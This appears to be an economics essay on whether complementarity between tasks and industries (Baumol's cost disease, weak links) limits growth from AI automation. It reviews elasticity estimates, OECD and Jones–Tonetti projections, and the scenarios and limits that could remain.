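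The estimate for long-run growth is the most relevant to the bottleneck argument because it concerns productivity gains. Baqaee and Farhi took each US industry's productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 and added it up in two ways. With sales shares fixed at their 1948 values, total TFP would have grown by 87%. With each year's actual shares, it grew by 68%. The difference is Baumol's cost disease, which is about 0.3 percentage points a year if the totals are sums of yearly growth rates, as in the paper's formula, or a little under 0.2 if they include compounding. This slowed growth noticeably but did not stop it.

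This calculation also uses observed shares, so it doesn't depend on Atalay's elasticity, but it can't show that complementarity caused the whole slowdown. As people get richer, they spend more of their money on services such as health care, whatever happens to prices, and the 19-point gap includes any effect of this on growth. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, found that the cost disease is twice as important for their preferred measure of welfare when rising incomes or changing tastes cause it as when substitution does.

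Uneven progress might also slow innovation itself. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) used regressions on five-year periods and found that an industry's TFP growth is about 0.9 percentage points lower when the variance of productivity growth among its suppliers doubles. They calculate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown about twice as fast in 1997–2007 if this variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level. But in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, Fernald and Piga (2023) repeated the analysis with better though less detailed data and found that uneven innovation among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth.

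## Applying the results to growth from AI

In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief put projected gains from AI into a model based on Baqaee and Farhi's. Jones and Tonetti, whose weak-link model is one of the main statements of the bottleneck argument, start from different premises. The March 2026 version of their paper assumes that tasks are complements, supports this with evidence about labour, machines and computers, and cites neither Atalay nor Baqaee and Farhi. Whether Atalay's estimate is right therefore need not affect their argument.

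### Projections based on the production network

The OECD economists first estimate how much more productive AI will make each industry over ten years. In Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 presentation of *Miracle or Myth?*, they multiply three numbers: a 30% gain in each task that AI can help with, the share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with, and the share of firms that adopt AI, which is 23% or 40%. If AI can help with half of an industry's tasks and 40% of firms adopt it, the industry becomes 6% more productive.

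These gains then go into a model in which industries buy from one another. The model has separate elasticities for switching between purchased inputs, between purchased inputs and an industry's own labour and capital, and between the products that consumers buy. The two scenarios with few frictions use standard elasticities from the literature and let labour and capital move freely between industries. A third scenario assumes that consumers hardly switch between products and that labour and capital stay in their current industries.

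In the 2024 paper, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly TFP growth in the United States. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and estimates a gain of up to 0.9 points. TFP in US private business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950, according to Jones and Tonetti, so an extra 0.9 points would be a large improvement but far from explosive growth.

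The 2026 paper finds that the Baumol effect stays small if either consumers switch easily enough between industries' products or labour and capital can move. In the economy with two equal industries, if one becomes 30% more productive, Hulten's rule gives a 14.0% rise in total output. Without reallocation, the rise is 13.0% with an elasticity of 0.5 but only 6.9% with an elasticity of 0.1. Letting workers move freely raises that 6.9% to 13.1%. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* explains that if workers had to stay, the improving industry's prices would fall further and its share of the economy would shrink more.

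These projections are a weak test of the bottleneck argument, because the argument concerns inputs that become ten or a hundred times cheaper, and in the main scenarios no industry can gain more than 30%. The 30% figure comes from seven experiments and field studies, all conducted before 2024, and the appendix calls the assumption relatively conservative. One reason is that several of the studies measured time saved, and a worker who finishes tasks in 40% less time can do 67% more of them per hour, not 40% more.

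Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by using Hulten's theorem alone. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The Chinese-language *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026) gives his result as at most 0.66% of extra TFP over a decade. His calculation leaves out bottlenecks because Hulten's theorem holds sales shares fixed. The result is low because Acemoglu expects AI to affect few tasks and save modest amounts on each. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

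### Goods and tasks

Atalay measured whether a furniture maker can replace lumber with another purchased material. Models of AI depend on whether a firm that can design chairs almost for free can make them with less sanding. Input-output tables do not record spending on tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's main evidence is the large literature on substitution between labour and capital. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within any given task, but different tasks are complements. When wages rise, firms therefore use less labour by shifting slightly between tasks and by giving some tasks to machines. Estimates of substitution between labour and capital include both responses, so they should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis with an average of 0.3 and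 more recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7.

This is a sensible way to get an upper limit, but the limit is loose. If the true elasticity between labour and capital is 0.7, the elasticity between tasks could be 0.3 or 0.6. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18% at their elasticity of 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.7, the same formula gives 2.6 times the original GDP.

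Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) came out in a new version as an NBER working paper on 23 November. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, takes two figures from their recent work. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times more productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68%. The CES formula gives a 68% fall for an elasticity of 0.2 without reallocation. The fall would be 39% at 0.3 and 8% at 0.5, so it depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly.

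### One year and several decades

Elasticities estimated from yearly data also cannot set a limit on growth over decades. The Indian factories that Peter and Ruane studied could easily swap materials after seven years, although they still struggled to replace energy with services. Defenders of the bottleneck argument can reply that industries that improved slowly have gained share over the long run, as they did in the US between 1948 and 2014. If inputs became easy to substitute over time, spending should have moved towards the industries that improved fastest.

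Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. They take this as a sign that the elasticity is below one. Filippucci and colleagues' presentation shows a similar pattern in US computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007 while the sector's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

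The direction of these changes supports Jones and Tonetti, but the size of the changes does not obviously support an elasticity as low as 0.3. In the simple model with full reallocation, a ninefold productivity gain and a fall in share from 2.2% to 1.7% imply an elasticity of about 0.88. An elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced the share to about 0.5%. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) also thinks that the elasticity of demand for computation has been close to one for decades, and that this has kept information technology's share of the economy roughly constant.

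The figure of 0.88 may be too high for the elasticity between tasks, because computers took over new tasks during this period, which raised their share and hid some of the effect of complementarity. On the other hand, if some production moved abroad, that lowered the US industry's share for reasons unrelated to substitution. A growth forecast has to include the spread of computers to new tasks anyway, so 0.88 may be the more relevant figure if AI spreads in the same way.

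The choice of elasticity matters less for growth over a decade than for the ceilings. Suppose AI improved half of the economy as much as computer manufacturing improved in those twelve years, and the other half did not improve. With full reallocation, output would rise 2.8-fold (8.9% a year) at an elasticity of 0.88 and 2.0-fold (6.1% a year) at 0.3. Both growth rates are several times the historical rate, but less than ten times it.

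### When machines take over the slow tasks

The discussion so far assumes that the slow half of the economy stays slow. Jones and Tonetti's history suggests that growth has mostly come from machines taking over slow tasks. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept improving but had not taken over any new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

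These figures are uncertain because they rest on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used to list the tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given year. If the true pace of automation was half of what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers. When machines take over half of the remaining tasks, the same workers can put twice as much effort into each task that is left. Output can then double even if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, provided machines also double the output of the automated tasks.

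When workers' and machines' shares of income are stable, Jones and Tonetti's model gives a simple formula for growth in income per person:

$$g=h+\frac{x}{1-e}$$

where h is how fast people improve at the tasks they still do, x is the fraction of those tasks that machines take over each year, and e is the elasticity between tasks. The model sets h at 0.5% a year, and Jones and Tonetti put x at a little under 2% for private business and about 4% for the computer industry. The next table shows how large x must be for income to grow by 20% a year, ten times the historical rate.

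| Elasticity between tasks | Share of remaining tasks automated each year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% |
| 0.3 | 13.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% |

Complementarity does not rule out explosive growth here, even with an elasticity of zero. It does raise the required pace of automation, which is far above anything in the historical data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. The formula suggests that disagreement about the speed of automation matters at least as much, because a tenfold difference in x has a much larger effect than any plausible difference in elasticity between 0 and 0.5.

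Automation can also speed itself up. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, machines take over research tasks as well as production tasks. More output pays for more research, which improves machines, which then take over more tasks. The strength of this loop depends on a number, Φ. If Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at a constant rate, and if it is above one, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti note that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden, Korinek and other economists have highlighted the possibility of explosive growth when AI automates both production and research.

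Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of assumptions. If automation continues at the pace of the whole private business sector, Φ is 0.95. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If the entire economy automates like the computer industry, Φ is about 2. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth instead eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve.

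The slow scenario is less reassuring beyond its first fifty years. With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing by 1% a year, the model's growth rate eventually rises to 19% a year. It would settle at 9% if Φ were 0.90, and growth would explode if Φ were slightly above one. Historical data don't allow nearly so precise an estimate of Φ.

In later simulations, which Jones showed in May 2026, growth rises faster and reaches 13% in the computer-industry scenario. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates this to 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2, down from 0.3 in March. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on a forecast that robots able to do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario implies that such robots will arrive in the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor thinks this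 difference in timing explains almost all of the disagreement about growth, and the formula above makes that plausible. Estimates of substitution between industries can't be used to predict when the robots will arrive, because that depends on engineering.

### Growth with fixed proportions and no human labour

If machines do eventually take over every task, low elasticities will no longer limit growth in themselves, because the economy can make more of every input in the proportions it needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses input-output data to calculate how fast such an economy could grow if it otherwise kept today's production methods.

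Jones and Tonetti's model starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. If a single industry produces all output using only capital, the growth rate is the share of output reinvested, divided by 2.5, minus 5%.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth with today's machines | Growth if machines are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 15% | 35% |
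| 75% | 25% | 55% |

These figures are illustrations, and they leave out the cost of the machines that replace the workers. Including it would lower every figure. At the 20% investment rate in Jones and Tonetti's model, replacing labour with today's machines would give growth of only 3%. Explosive growth requires much more reinvestment, better machines, or both. If machines keep getting better, the growth rate keeps rising.

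### Limits that could remain

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They also suggest thinking about income levels before growth rates. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year doubles income, while growth of 16.6% a year multiplies it by ten.

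Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires several conditions at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, including to messy jobs that are hard to define. People must not shift their spending towards things that automation can't multiply, such as scarce physical inputs or services they want from another person. Firms have to invest and find buyers, cyberattacks must not destroy too much value, and AI has to speed up research. The first two conditions restate the bottleneck argument. If people still want human teachers or live musicians when machines could do the same work, human labour remains a necessary input.

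Bayesian Investor expects scarce physical inputs, such as energy, to become the main constraint after human labour. Land, unlike energy, is fixed in supply, and regulation could have a similar effect if permits for mines and power lines take as long as they do now. How much a fixed input limits growth depends on its share of spending as well as on the elasticity of substitution. If land and other fixed inputs take 5% of spending, total output can rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 2.1-fold at 0.2. At 20% growth a year, output would reach the first limit in about 16 years and the second in about four.

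Philip Trammell has argued that new goods can produce an effect like Baumol's even after full automation. GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending, so if people keep moving their spending to newly invented products, the older products that machines make in ever larger quantities count for less and less. Suppose output of the older products doubles every year but they account for only 5% of spending, while output of the newer ones grows by 3%. Measured GDP then grows by about 8%. Output of most of what people buy today could therefore grow explosively while measured GDP grows much more slowly.
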